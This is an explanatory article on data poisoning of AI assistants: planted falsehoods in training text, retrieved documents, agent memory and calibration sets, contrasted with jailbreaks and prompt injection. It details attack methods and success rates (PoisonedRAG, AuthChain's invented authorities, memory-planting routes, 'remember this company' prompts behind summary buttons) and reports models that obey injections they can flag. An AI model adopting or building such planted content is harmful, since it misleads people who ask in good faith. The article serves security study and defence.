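# Poisoning the grounding and calibration data of AI systems: how it skews outputs, how it differs from jailbreaking, and how it can be detected

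## What are grounding and calibration, and where can an attacker reach them?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that learns from a huge amount of text how to continue a passage. Its answers depend on data that users never see: the text its developer trained it on, the documents it looks up, and the ratings people gave to earlier replies. Data poisoning means planting or altering such data so that a system built on it behaves as the attacker wants. The user does nothing unusual when asking a question, and the answer looks normal.

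Grounding data is the training text, retrieved documents, search results and stored memory that a model's factual claims are based on. Calibration is how closely a system's confidence matches how often it is right. Developers adjust a trained model's outputs and confidence with calibration signals, which include user ratings, preference labels and held-out examples with known answers (a calibration set). An attacker who can write to the grounding data can change what an assistant claims. Write access to a calibration signal lets an attacker change how sure the assistant sounds, and sometimes what it claims.

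### One question and the data behind it

Suppose a user asks which of two medicines, A or B, is safer for an older patient. Data from all of these stages can bear on the reply:

| Stage | Data that enters | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Training on web text | Crawled pages, public datasets, private archives, machine-written text | Anyone with a website; dataset publishers; suppliers; insiders |
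| Tuning on preferences | Example answers, comparisons between answers, user feedback | Contractors and crowd workers; open-source contributors; users; insiders |
| Setting confidence | Held-out questions with known answers | Labellers; suppliers; insiders; users, where their ratings serve as labels |
| Retrieval | Web pages, company files, emails, databases | Anyone, on the public web; customers, suppliers and staff, in a private collection |
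| Memory | Notes and records from earlier sessions | The user; authors of material the assistant reads and saves; other users, where several share one memory |
| Answer | The question, the fetched material, the developer's standing instructions | The user; insiders |

Training on web text uses by far the most data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of training text (a token is a word or a piece of one). The sources include Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages; pages that OpenAI's own crawler gathered between about 2018 and December 2025; private datasets from third parties; and text that other models wrote. The crawled domains include community sites and document-sharing services, and strangers can post on many such sites. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and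 the US standards agency NIST (2025) warns that an attacker may also be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, mentions Common Crawl, datasets from the code-sharing site GitHub and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, licensed material, and scanned or otherwise acquired physical texts. An outside review, AIAL's *Claude Opus 5*, found that Common Crawl is the only individual dataset the summary describes. A pharmacologist could not use the summary to find out which pages about medicine B went into the model.

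A freshly trained model only continues text, so developers next tune it on example answers and on people's choices between two replies. Far fewer people can write to this data than to the original training text, but each contribution may count for more. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that organisations typically collect instruction data from crowd workers and open-source communities, whose contributions are hard to vet. Ordinary users can also contribute. Anthropic may train on chats and coding sessions when a user gives feedback through the thumbs buttons or otherwise permits it, and OpenAI may train on conversations from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex unless the user opts out. Neither company's summary gives a figure for how much one user's contribution counts.

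The real cases of training-data poisoning that NIST collects all used this kind of open channel, in systems that kept learning from whatever people sent them. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016, and within 24 hours users had taught it enough bad behaviour that the company took it down. Attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to mislead its spam filter. On VirusTotal, a service for sharing malware samples, someone submitted near-copies of one ransomware family until the system misclassified it. NIST considers poisoning difficult in the real world without such a channel, because the attacker needs some control over training.

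A system can derive its confidence from the probabilities that the model assigns to its own words, or the model can write out a figure, such as "90% sure". The two can differ. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites research in which models tuned on human feedback wrote out confidence scores that were more reliable than the underlying probabilities. A developer may then use a calibration set to correct the scores, or to set a threshold below which the system declines to answer or offers several candidates (conformal prediction is the best-known method of this type). A calibration set can be much smaller than the training text, but people label it, so a contractor who marks wrong answers about medicine B as correct makes the system look more accurate on that subject than it is.

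Many assistants also look things up. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system fetches documents for each question and the model answers from them. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, divide the process into six steps:

1. The system draws raw content from outside sources.
2. It cuts the content into passages and turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts passages of similar meaning close together.
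3. When the question about A and B arrives, it searches for relevant passages, re-ranks them and keeps a few.
4. It places those passages in the model's input beside the question.
5. The model writes an answer.
6. The system delivers the answer, with any correction the operator has provided for.

An attacker whose passage survives step 3 has put text in front of the model without touching the model or the user's prompt, so NIST's caution about training applies poorly to retrieval. NIST treats the ability to alter what a system reads at run time ("resource control") as separate from control over training data. RAG lets an operator update what a system knows without retraining it, and an attacker can exploit the same property. A false page about medicine B has no effect through training until a developer next trains on it, but it can affect retrieval as soon as it is indexed. *A Lifecycle and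 Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists web pages, PDFs, emails, support tickets and code repositories among the material an outsider might control.

Researchers have studied how to poison the collection more than how to protect it. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues classify, 42 describe attacks that plant content in the collection before retrieval. Only 4 of the 56 defence papers describe defences that work mainly at that stage. The counts are rough because experts picked most of the survey's papers from 552 eligible works, but the imbalance is large.

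A planted page reaches the top of the results more easily when few reliable pages cover the topic. Such a topic is called a data void, and a handful of planted pages can dominate its results. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) gives the example of Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. Bing and Google reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first page held mostly automatically generated listings, and Bing's logs for February 2018 showed almost no searches for it. Anyone with a new website and a little search optimisation could have reached that first page, and fewer than 3% of Bing queries led a user on to the second. Voids can also open suddenly. After a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, manipulators rushed to tie the town's name to the left-wing Antifa movement before good reporting could fill the results.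 A question about two long-established medicines probably doesn't fall into a void, but one about a drug approved last month might, as might one about an old drug in combination with a rare disease.

Memory is the stage users are least likely to think about. Some assistants save notes or records of past tasks and consult them later, so a false note about medicine B can outlast the conversation that produced it. Xu and colleagues describe several attacks that plant records in the memory of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools) to influence what the agents later retrieve, plan or do.

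Finally, the model combines everything into a reply, following the developer's standing instructions. An insider with access to those instructions or to the data stores doesn't need the indirect routes above.

### Calibration in numbers

An assistant is calibrated at 90% confidence if 90 of every 100 answers it gives at that confidence are right. If only 60 are right, its confidence is 30 percentage points too high, and a reader who trusted the 90% figure gets 40 wrong answers instead of the expected 10.

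The usual summary measure is expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. To compute it, sort $N$ answers into $M$ groups by confidence, find the gap in each group, and weight each gap by the group's share of all answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

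Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in group $m$, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ the share of them that are right, and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ their average confidence. Suppose the 100 answers above form one group, and a second group holds 300 answers at 70% confidence, of which 216 (72%) are right. Then

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \frac{100}{400}\,|0.60 - 0.90| + \frac{300}{400}\,|0.72 - 0.70| = 0.075 + 0.015 = 0.09.$$

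So confidence and accuracy differ by 9 points on average. Zero would be perfect.

ECE ignores the direction of miscalibration, as *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) points out. The first group here is overconfident and the second slightly underconfident, and both add to the total. ECE also depends on the number of groups, as *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes. If all 400 answers are put in a single group, average confidence is 75%, accuracy is 69%, and the ECE drops to 0.06, though no answer has changed. The same paper warns about systems with high accuracy. A model that is right 98% of the time and always reports 99% confidence has an ECE of 0.01, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

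For poisoning, I would expect the averaging to matter most.

Suppose an attacker corrupts the assistant's confidence on medicine B alone, so that 100 answers show the 30-point gap while 9,900 answers on other subjects stay perfectly calibrated. The ECE is 100/10,000 × 0.30, or 0.003, which most developers would consider excellent. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) defines an alternative, the maximum calibration error, as the largest gap at any confidence level. This measure would show the full 30 points only if no other answers shared the medicine answers' confidence level. Otherwise, the well-calibrated answers at that level would reduce the measured gap, and the developer would have to measure calibration separately for each subject to see the damage.

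### Several literatures, no common name

These attacks have no single name. Researchers call them data poisoning when they target training text, knowledge poisoning when they target retrieved documents, preference poisoning when they target ratings, and calibration attacks when they target confidence. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) sorts earlier studies by the stage they attack, from web text through instruction and preference data to an agent's memory or retrieval base. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang argue that "poisoning" is too vague by itself because the target could be training data, a document collection, a memory or even a monitoring log, but they don't list calibration sets.

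Researchers use the same terms differently even within one branch. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) found in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that "stealthiness" is used both for poison that is hard to detect and for poison that makes up a small share of the data. Some researchers also say "poisoning" when the attacker controls the training procedure and hands over a finished model. Fendley and colleagues call this model poisoning to distinguish it from data poisoning.

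"Calibration data" has a second meaning that can mislead anyone searching the literature. Engineers who compress a model by storing its internal numbers less precisely often run sample text through it to decide how to round them, and they call that text calibration data. This use of the term is unrelated to whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

### What the attacker gets

Poisoned data can affect the answer about medicines A and B in three ways. The assistant may make a false claim, such as that B causes liver failure when it does not. It may give a slanted selection of true claims, citing every trial in which A did well and leaving out those that favoured B. Or it may express the wrong level of certainty, recommending A with 95% confidence when the evidence supports 60%. A fact-checker who goes sentence by sentence can catch the false claim but would pass the slanted answer,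 and could not judge the confidence from one answer because calibration is a property of many answers together.

Any of these effects can be constant or can depend on a trigger. A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025) describe how an attacker injects the behaviour through poisoned training, then activates it with the trigger. Early triggers were rare strings of letters, while later ones include a sentence structure or an archaic style. An attacker who wants to mislead people asking in good faith does not type their questions, so the trigger has to be something those people would write anyway, such as a brand name. The model behaves normally without the trigger, so a test that never mentions the brand will not reveal the backdoor.

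Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the system gives the output the attacker wanted. If 80 of 100 test questions about medicine B produce the false warning, the rate is 80%. Researchers need to compare this with the rate for the unpoisoned system, which might have given the warning in 10 of those cases. The rate also doesn't measure how hard it was to plant the poison, because experimenters often plant it themselves. It works best for false claims, because a tester can search an answer for a false statement. Scoring a slant requires judging what a fair answer would have included, and a tester can detect a shift in confidence only by comparing the system's confidence with a record of how often it was right.

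## How do these attacks differ from jailbreaks and prompt injection?

A jailbreak is a prompt a user enters to get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Someone who wants bomb-making instructions might present the request as a scene in a novel and keep rewording it until the model complies. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in a web page, an email or a file, and the model follows them as if its user had typed them. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes this outsider as a third party, neither the user nor the AI. Data poisoning often involves an outsider too, but the planted text doesn't have to contain instructions. A false sentence about medicine B is enough if the model treats it as evidence.

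| | Jailbreak | Prompt injection | Data poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the hostile text | The user | An outsider whose page, email or file the model reads | Anyone who can write to training text, retrieved documents, memory, ratings or a calibration set |
| Where it enters | The user's own message | Material the model reads during a task | Stored data, usually before the victim asks anything |
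| Whom it harms | Other people, if the user acts on the output | The user, whose data or money the model may give away | People who ask in good faith and rely on the answer |
| How long it lasts | One conversation | As long as the text is in the model's input | Until someone removes the planted data and, if a model has trained on it, retrains or replaces the model |
| How many users it reaches | One, though users can share a prompt that works | Everyone whose assistant reads that page or file | Everyone who asks about the topic; one person, if the target is a personal memory |
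| What a log of the conversation shows | A strange request, then forbidden output | An ordinary request, then often an action nobody asked for; also the command, if the log keeps fetched material | An ordinary question and an ordinary-looking answer |
| What repairs it | More refusal training; filters on requests and replies | Removing the text; limits on what the assistant may do without asking | Finding and deleting the planted data; correcting labels; retraining |

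Fixes for these attacks are all partial. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). With poisoning, someone has to notice the problem before it can be fixed, and deleting a false page does not fix a model that was already trained on it.

How long an attack lasts matters a lot to the attacker. A jailbreak or an injection works only when it is in the model's input, so the attacker has to supply it every time. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, contrast this with poisoning an assistant's memory, which takes one successful write.

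The categories can also combine. Poisoned training can itself install a jailbreak, so that the finished model complies with requests it would otherwise refuse.

### Who notices that something went wrong

A jailbreak user wants the forbidden output and can see whether the model produced it. A victim of poisoning asks about medicines A and B and gets a skewed but fluent answer, perhaps with a citation. Neither the question nor the answer breaks any rule. The user sees no reason to complain, so the developer may never hear about the problem.

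Poisoning is also harder to find afterwards. A reviewer checking conversation logs for jailbreaks can search for strange prompts and for content that the model should never produce. To find poisoning, the reviewer would have to know which claims about medicine B are false, and then trace each one back to a document, a memory or a training run.

Prompt injection falls somewhere between jailbreaking and poisoning. The user has asked for something ordinary, but the attacker usually wants a visible action, such as a payment or a forwarded email. The command is also present in the text the system reads, though it is usually hidden from people. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) cites a survey of 1.2 billion web addresses that confirmed about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages. Roughly 70% were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't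 display, such as HTML comments and metadata.

### Why refusals and filters miss a plain falsehood

Refusal training teaches a model to turn down certain kinds of request. A question about the safety of two medicines isn't one of them, and a model that refused such questions would be much less useful. Refusal training doesn't cover the planted sentence either, because it isn't a request.

Refusals help when an injected instruction is suspicious. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that attackers most often try to persuade ChatGPT to send secret information from a conversation to a third party. Most of the attempts the company knows of fail because the safety-trained agent refuses.

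An operator can also put a filter between the retrieved material and the model. Rai built and tested one. Rai had a large model write 5,233 pairs of a user question and a retrieved text, some containing hostile instructions, and had another model check the labels. Rai then trained a much smaller model on part of this set to sort the pairs into safe, suspicious and malicious. On 659 examples held back for testing, the smaller model caught 99.4% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 2.6% of the harmless texts.

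Rai then tried the filter on 300 passages from PoisonedRAG, a published attack that plants fabricated documents in a collection. Each passage is fluent prose that supports a wrong answer to a particular question and contains no instructions.

| Filter | Share caught: attacks with instructions | Share caught: false passages without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 68.8% | 0% |
| Small model before tuning | 11.6% | 14.3% |
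| Same model after tuning | 99.4% | 0.7% |

The tuned filter labelled 298 of the 300 false passages safe and did worse than the same model before tuning. Rai's explanation is that training on instruction attacks made the model better at detecting that one pattern but less likely to flag other suspicious text. About 500 of the synthetic examples were labelled "poisoning", but none contained plain fabricated facts.

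The figures in both columns are rough estimates. The same generator wrote the training and test examples, so 99.4% is probably too high for real attacks. The test on false passages included no true ones, and the untuned model flagged 5.9% of harmless texts in the main test, so some of its 14.3% may come from indiscriminate flagging. But these problems are far too small to explain the gap between 99.4% and 0.7%.

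Filters built against jailbreaks work poorly even against prompt injection. Llama Guard 3 1B, a general safety filter from Meta, caught 43.7% of Rai's instruction attacks but also flagged 45.9% of the harmless texts, which is no better than guessing. Checking the user's questions doesn't help either. When Rai blanked out the retrieved text and left only the questions, the tuned filter caught no attacks.

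Injection detectors also miss some commands that sound harmless. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested three detectors on a mildly worded instruction inside an ordinary document, and all three scored it near zero (0.070, 0.005 and 0.003). One of them, made by the security company Protect AI, gave the same instruction 0.523 when the instruction appeared alone. The paper attributes the low scores to the instruction's lack of harmful content. A request to remember a company as a trustworthy source is similarly mild, so these detectors might well miss it too.

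A model that can recognise an attack may still obey it. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) asked fifteen models to carry out tasks on web pages with injected commands and, separately, to judge whether the pages contained an attack. In 74% of the cases where a model obeyed the command, it flagged the page in the other test.

OpenAI observes that prompt injections increasingly resemble social engineering, and that detecting the more developed ones becomes as hard as detecting a lie or misinformation, often without the necessary context. Planted falsehoods are this hard to detect from the start, because a filter can't identify them by their wording alone. "This medicine can cause liver failure" is true of some drugs and false of others. A filter would need reliable knowledge of the subject, and if the operator had that in a usable form, the assistant could answer from it directly. Xu and colleagues conclude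 that injection detection and model alignment can't prevent the poisoning of a document collection by themselves, and that operators also need to check what enters the collection and where it came from.

### Does the attack work without its commands?

In most cases a simple test separates injection from poisoning: delete every command from the hostile text and ask whether the attack still works.

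In 2025, outside researchers reported to OpenAI an email that looked like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring but told the reader's assistant to find an employee's name and address and submit them to an outside site. In testing, it worked 50% of the time when the user had asked for research on the day's emails. This is prompt injection, because removing the instructions would leave only an ordinary email about restructuring. A planted page claiming that medicine B causes liver failure contains no instructions to remove, and neither does a wrong label in a calibration set, so both are poisoning.

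The test can also give an answer of degree. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) measured how often outdated documents led two small models, from the Qwen and Llama families, to give wrong answers. Nobody had planted these documents, but they are a fair stand-in for false text with no command in it. The experimenters varied whether they explicitly told the model to follow the retrieved evidence:

| Model | Wrong answers, document alone | Wrong answers, model told to follow it |
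|---|---|---|
| Qwen (51 questions) | 37% | 75% |
| Llama (53 questions) | 30% | 66% |

The instruction roughly doubled the number of answers that went wrong, but about a third went wrong without it. In each model, adding the instruction turned 19 answers from right to wrong and corrected none. Also labelling the document "most current" had no detectable further effect. The samples are small, and larger models may rely less on old documents. Still, a filter that removed every command would have left many of the wrong answers.

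Memory is the hardest case to classify because text can get into it with or without a command. Dash and colleagues describe six ways for an outsider to plant a memory in an AI agent without direct access to its memory store. Two of them work only if a hostile page includes a command for the agent to save something, either immediately or when the user next says something like "yes".

The other routes exploit the agent's own habits:

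- Many agents have standing instructions to save anything relevant or important, so a made-up fact that looks relevant gets saved.
- When a conversation grows too long, an agent condenses it into notes. An attacker who repeats a claim across several sources makes it look important enough to keep.
- An agent may store records of past tasks to learn from, and an attacker can forge a record of a "successful" one.
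- Some agents turn a completed task into a reusable procedure, including any step that the attacker slipped in.

The researchers tested their attacks on two agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, and reported an average success rate of 50.46%. The agent that wrote and read its memory more readily was easier to exploit. They found that existing defences against prompt injection covered the attacks only partially, because a made-up fact in the right format contains no pattern they can detect.

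### Microsoft's study of "Summarize with AI" links

In February 2026 Microsoft published a study of companies trying to add information about themselves to AI assistants' memories. Over 60 days, its security researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found at least 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services. All were real businesses, and one sells security products. Free website plugins let companies add links containing such prompts easily.

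The links were usually behind a button for summarising a page with AI. Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained a request for the summary, followed by an instruction to remember the company as, for instance, a trusted source on its subject. The most aggressive prompts included whole paragraphs of advertising copy for the assistant to save.

The 50 prompts Microsoft observed were attempts, and it gives no success rate. It reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The clearest evidence that the method can work is Microsoft's own demonstration with a fictitious productivity website. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* describes screenshots in which, after the click, the assistant's saved memories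 list the site as the user's preferred source of productivity advice. The article also claims that pretty much every major assistant is vulnerable, but Microsoft only found prompts aimed at several major assistants and didn't show that each one saved the memory.

Every prompt in the study contained a command such as "remember", but this may partly reflect how the researchers searched. The queries that Microsoft published for other security teams look for "remember", "trusted" and similar words, and such a search would miss any link without them.

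Without the request to remember, the link would only produce a summary, unless the assistant saved something without being asked. The attack is therefore prompt injection at the moment of the click, though an unusual case, because the command arrives in the box where the user types. In a log, the request would appear to come from the user, and a defence that separates the user's instructions from outside content may well treat it as the user's own.

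The attack begins as a prompt injection, but once the assistant has saved the memory, the entry counts as poisoned grounding data under the same test. The entry in Microsoft's demonstration is a false statement about what the user prefers, and it can influence later answers without any further command. Suppose the company sells medicine B, and a user clicks its button in March. If the user asks about the two medicines in May, the answer may favour B, even though the log of that conversation will contain no link or strange request.

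Microsoft classifies the links as both prompt injection and memory poisoning. In *Manipulating AI Summarization Features* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier calls the practice "LLM optimization", along the same lines as search-engine optimisation, and expects it to become big business. The term fits the companies' motive well but their method less well, because the links give the assistant orders in the user's name, while a company that improves its own web pages in the hope that an assistant will cite them does not.

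Laboratory work gives a better idea of how often assistants save planted memories, though the memories are delivered differently. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested instructions hidden in documents that a user asks an assistant to read. Each instruction was optimised over many rounds to make the assistant save a false memory about the user, such as a preference for some brand. For memories about preferences and behaviour, GPT-5.5 saved the false entry in 99.8% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 64.2%. A cruder version, which put the same content in a fake user review, succeeded in 4.2% and 0% of trials, so the higher rates are little evidence of how often the hastily written prompts behind a marketing button succeed.

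After saving the false memory, the system retrieved it in 90 to 95% of cases when a later conversation touched on the same subject, but in only 3 to 8% when the subject was unrelated. This suits an advertiser, whose planted preference usually stays hidden until the user asks about that kind of product. Retrieved memories influenced the assistant's behaviour in 42 to 85% of tests, depending on the model.

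The researchers also tried the attack by hand on the live web versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and it planted the memory in 24 of 25 attempts on each. They chose these cases from attacks that had already succeeded, so the result confirms that the attack works on live products but doesn't measure how often such attacks succeed in general.

Adding warnings to the assistant's standing instructions helped some models much more than others. With the best-tuned warnings, Kimi-K2.6 saved 6.2% of the false memories about preferences and behaviour, but it saved 64.6% when the attackers adapted their text to the warnings.

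Users can undo this kind of poisoning. Microsoft advises them to open their assistant's memory settings from time to time and delete entries they don't remember creating.

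## How does a planted document become a model's answer?

A planted page changes an answer only if the retriever (the part of a RAG system that searches the collection) picks it for the user's question and the language model repeats its claim. The attacker can influence both steps through the wording of the page.

### How a retriever chooses passages

The retriever computes an embedding (a list of numbers) for the question and scores every stored passage by how close its own embedding lies to the question's. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, write the score of a passage $T$ for a question $Q$ as

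$$S(Q,T) = \mathrm{Sim}\bigl(f_Q(Q),\, f_T(T)\bigr)$$

Here $f_Q$ turns the question into an embedding, $f_T$ does the same for the passage, and Sim is often the dot product, which multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. The retriever returns the $k$ highest-scoring passages. In most of the experiments below, $k$ is 5.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a question about the safety of medicine B has the embedding (0.8, 0.6):

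- A genuine trial report at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96.
- A gardening article at (0.6, −0.8) scores 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.
- A planted passage that opens by repeating the question might lie at (0.75, 0.66) and score 0.996, which puts it above the trial report.

The score measures how closely a passage resembles the question, not whether it is true, and the attacker chooses the passage's words. Adding millions of unrelated articles, on gardening for example, wouldn't make the planted passage less likely to be retrieved, because they would all score near zero. It competes only with the few genuine passages close to the question.

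The system then gives the model the top $k$ passages and the question, usually with an instruction to answer from the passages. In the PoisonedRAG experiments, the prompt also included an instruction to say "I don't know" if the passages didn't contain the answer. This wording helps the attacker because it discourages the model from relying on what it learned in training.

### Two conditions for a planted passage

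Zou and colleagues derive two conditions for a successful attack. The retriever must rank the planted passage among the top $k$ for the target question (the retrieval condition), and the model must produce the attacker's answer when given the passage (the generation condition). They test the generation condition with the passage as the only context, reasoning that a passage that works alone is more likely to work beside others. An attacker can run this test on any language model without accessing the target system.

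For a single planted passage, the chance of success is the product of two probabilities:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{adopted} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

The formula assumes that the model wouldn't have given the attacker's answer anyway. In *One Shot Dominance*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2025) planted one PoisonedRAG passage for each of 100 questions. The retriever found the passage for 93 questions, and GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer to 25. It therefore adopted the claim in 25/93, or 27%, of the cases where the passage was retrieved, and the formula gives 0.93 × 0.27 = 0.25. At that adoption rate, retrieving the passage every time would have raised the attacker's success rate by only two points, whereas the rate would have reached 93% if GPT-4o had adopted the claim whenever the passage was retrieved.

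A planted passage can be retrieved but fail to change the answer, or contain a false claim but not be retrieved. In the *PoisonedRAG* experiments, passages containing only the text of the question were retrieved every time, but the attack succeeded in just 2 to 6% of cases because they made no claim. When the passages contained only the false claim, the result depended on the dataset. On one, these passages filled about half of the retrieved slots and the attack succeeded 69% of the time. On another, they filled almost all of the slots and the attack always succeeded.

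### PoisonedRAG and the five slots

PoisonedRAG was the first systematic demonstration of this kind of attack on a language model with retrieval. The attacker chooses a question and a wrong answer, then has a language model write about 30 words supporting that answer, which are meant to make the target model repeat it. The attacker puts the question in front of this text to get the passage retrieved. GPT-4 needed only one to three attempts on average to write each passage. The attacker can't read the collection or query the target's retriever or model, but can add five passages for each question.

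The experimenters used 100 questions from each of three public datasets. Natural Questions has 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, HotpotQA has 5.2 million, and MS-MARCO has 8.8 million passages from web pages. Across eight models, including GPT-4, PaLM 2 and several from the Llama 2 and Vicuna families, the attack succeeded in 88 to 99% of cases, and the rate was above 90% in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. Without the attack, PaLM 2 answered 70 to 83% of the questions correctly.

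A program scored these answers by checking whether they contained the wrong answer, which sometimes overstated the attack's success. In one case, GPT-4 generated an answer in which John Williams had composed *The Phantom of the Opera* "in an alternate universe", followed by the real composer's name, and the program counted this as a successful attack. When people checked the Natural Questions answers, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 dropped from 97% to 92%.

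The attack hardly affected other questions. When the experimenters asked 1,000 questions they hadn't targeted, the system retrieved a planted passage for 0.3% of them, and no answer changed. An operator who checks the system's general accuracy would see no difference.

Five passages matter because the model reads five. Planted passages took 89 to 100% of the available slots, depending on the dataset, so the model usually had little or no genuine evidence to compare them with. The experimenters also fixed the number of planted passages among the five and measured how often the attack succeeded:

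| Planted passages among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

With several planted passages, the second factor in the product depends on how many of them the retriever returns. If $j$ is that number, then

$$P(\text{success}) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} P(j\ \text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{adopted} \mid j\ \text{retrieved})$$

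Retrieving more passages weakens the attack but does not stop it. With $k$ raised to 50, five planted passages are at most a tenth of what the model reads, yet PoisonedRAG still succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA questions. Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, re-ran the attack with GPT-3.5 and the same $k$ and got higher rates, with 67% on Natural Questions, 87% on HotpotQA and 64% on MS-MARCO. The two tests used different models and different planted passages, and the later one used a smaller collection for at least some questions. The gap between 41% and 87% is therefore hard to explain, but either rate would be a serious problem for an operator.

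*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted passages outnumber those that contain the correct answer. The 44 to 54% success rate with one planted passage in five doesn't necessarily contradict this, because the other four passages didn't necessarily contain the correct answer. Natural Questions labels little more than one passage per question as relevant, so a lone planted passage may often have competed with a single correct one. The claim is probably too strong as a rule, since success rises gradually with each added passage, but the 90% figures do depend on planted passages outnumbering correct ones.

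### Attacks with a single document

An attacker who plants only one document per question has to rely more on what that document says. This attack is also harder to spot, because some detectors look for the same suspicious answer in several retrieved passages, and a single document may not produce that repetition. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such detector.

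Chang and colleagues identify three reasons why a lone false document tends to fail. Models are more likely to give an answer that appears in several passages, and one that agrees with what they learned in training. Copying the question into the document also makes the text unnatural and therefore less credible. Their attack, AuthChain, uses a language model to write a document that directly addresses the question and connects every person, place or event in it to the false answer. It also attributes the claim to a fitting institution and gives it a recent date. For example, a false page about medicine B might cite a new notice from a drug regulator.

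They tested AuthChain on the same three datasets with six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, two Llama 3 models and DeepSeek-V3. One document per question succeeded in 74 to 90% of cases. The results for GPT-4o on MS-MARCO show what each component adds. The last column is the success rate divided by the retrieval rate:

| Single planted document | Retrieved | Attack succeeded | Adopted when retrieved |
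|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG passage | 93% | 25% | 27% |
| Passage with a command to give the false answer (HijackRAG) | 81% | 25% | 31% |
| AuthChain, linked evidence only | 89% | 54% | 61% |
| AuthChain, invented authority only | 68% | 47% | 69% |
| AuthChain, complete | 91% | 84% | 92% |

The complete document was no easier to retrieve than the PoisonedRAG passage, so its whole advantage came from the model being more likely to adopt its answer once retrieved. It was also more effective than an explicit command, which is a problem for operators who rely on filters for hidden instructions. This gap between AuthChain and PoisonedRAG is the largest in the study for any combination of model and dataset. For DeepSeek-V3 on the same dataset, the PoisonedRAG passage succeeded 57% of the time and AuthChain 83%.

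Another experiment in *One Shot Dominance* measured how much citing an invented authority helps a false answer compete with a majority of correct documents. The researchers took 118 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without any documents and altered the correct answer in genuine passages. When three-quarters of the documents were correct, GPT-4o gave the false answer only 2.5% of the time. After the researchers added an institution and a recent date to the altered passages, the figure rose to 46.1%. GPT-4o could probably answer most of these questions without documents too, so neither its training nor the correct majority reliably protected it.

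*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) describes a newer attack that presents the false answer as a change in the facts. The planted documents first acknowledge the accepted answer, then describe invented events that made it obsolete, and finally claim that several authorities now agree on the new one. In the paper's example, an archive has supposedly found contracts showing that a film role belonged to a different cast member. This format exploits the fact that RAG is supposed to let new documents override a model's outdated knowledge.

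On four small models from the Llama and Qwen families, ToxicRAG succeeded in 86 to 91% of cases on Natural Questions, 74 to 80% on HotpotQA and 61 to 63% on MS-MARCO. It matched or beat the best competing attack in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by up to 11 points.

These figures need more caution than AuthChain's. Lu and colleagues didn't search the full datasets. Their Natural Questions collection held just 115 to 127 genuine passages and 100 planted ones, so nearly half the passages were planted. They also acknowledge counting retrieval as successful if the top five contained any planted document, even one written for a different question. By that measure the retrieval rate was 100%, but five passages drawn at random would include a planted one about 95% of the time.

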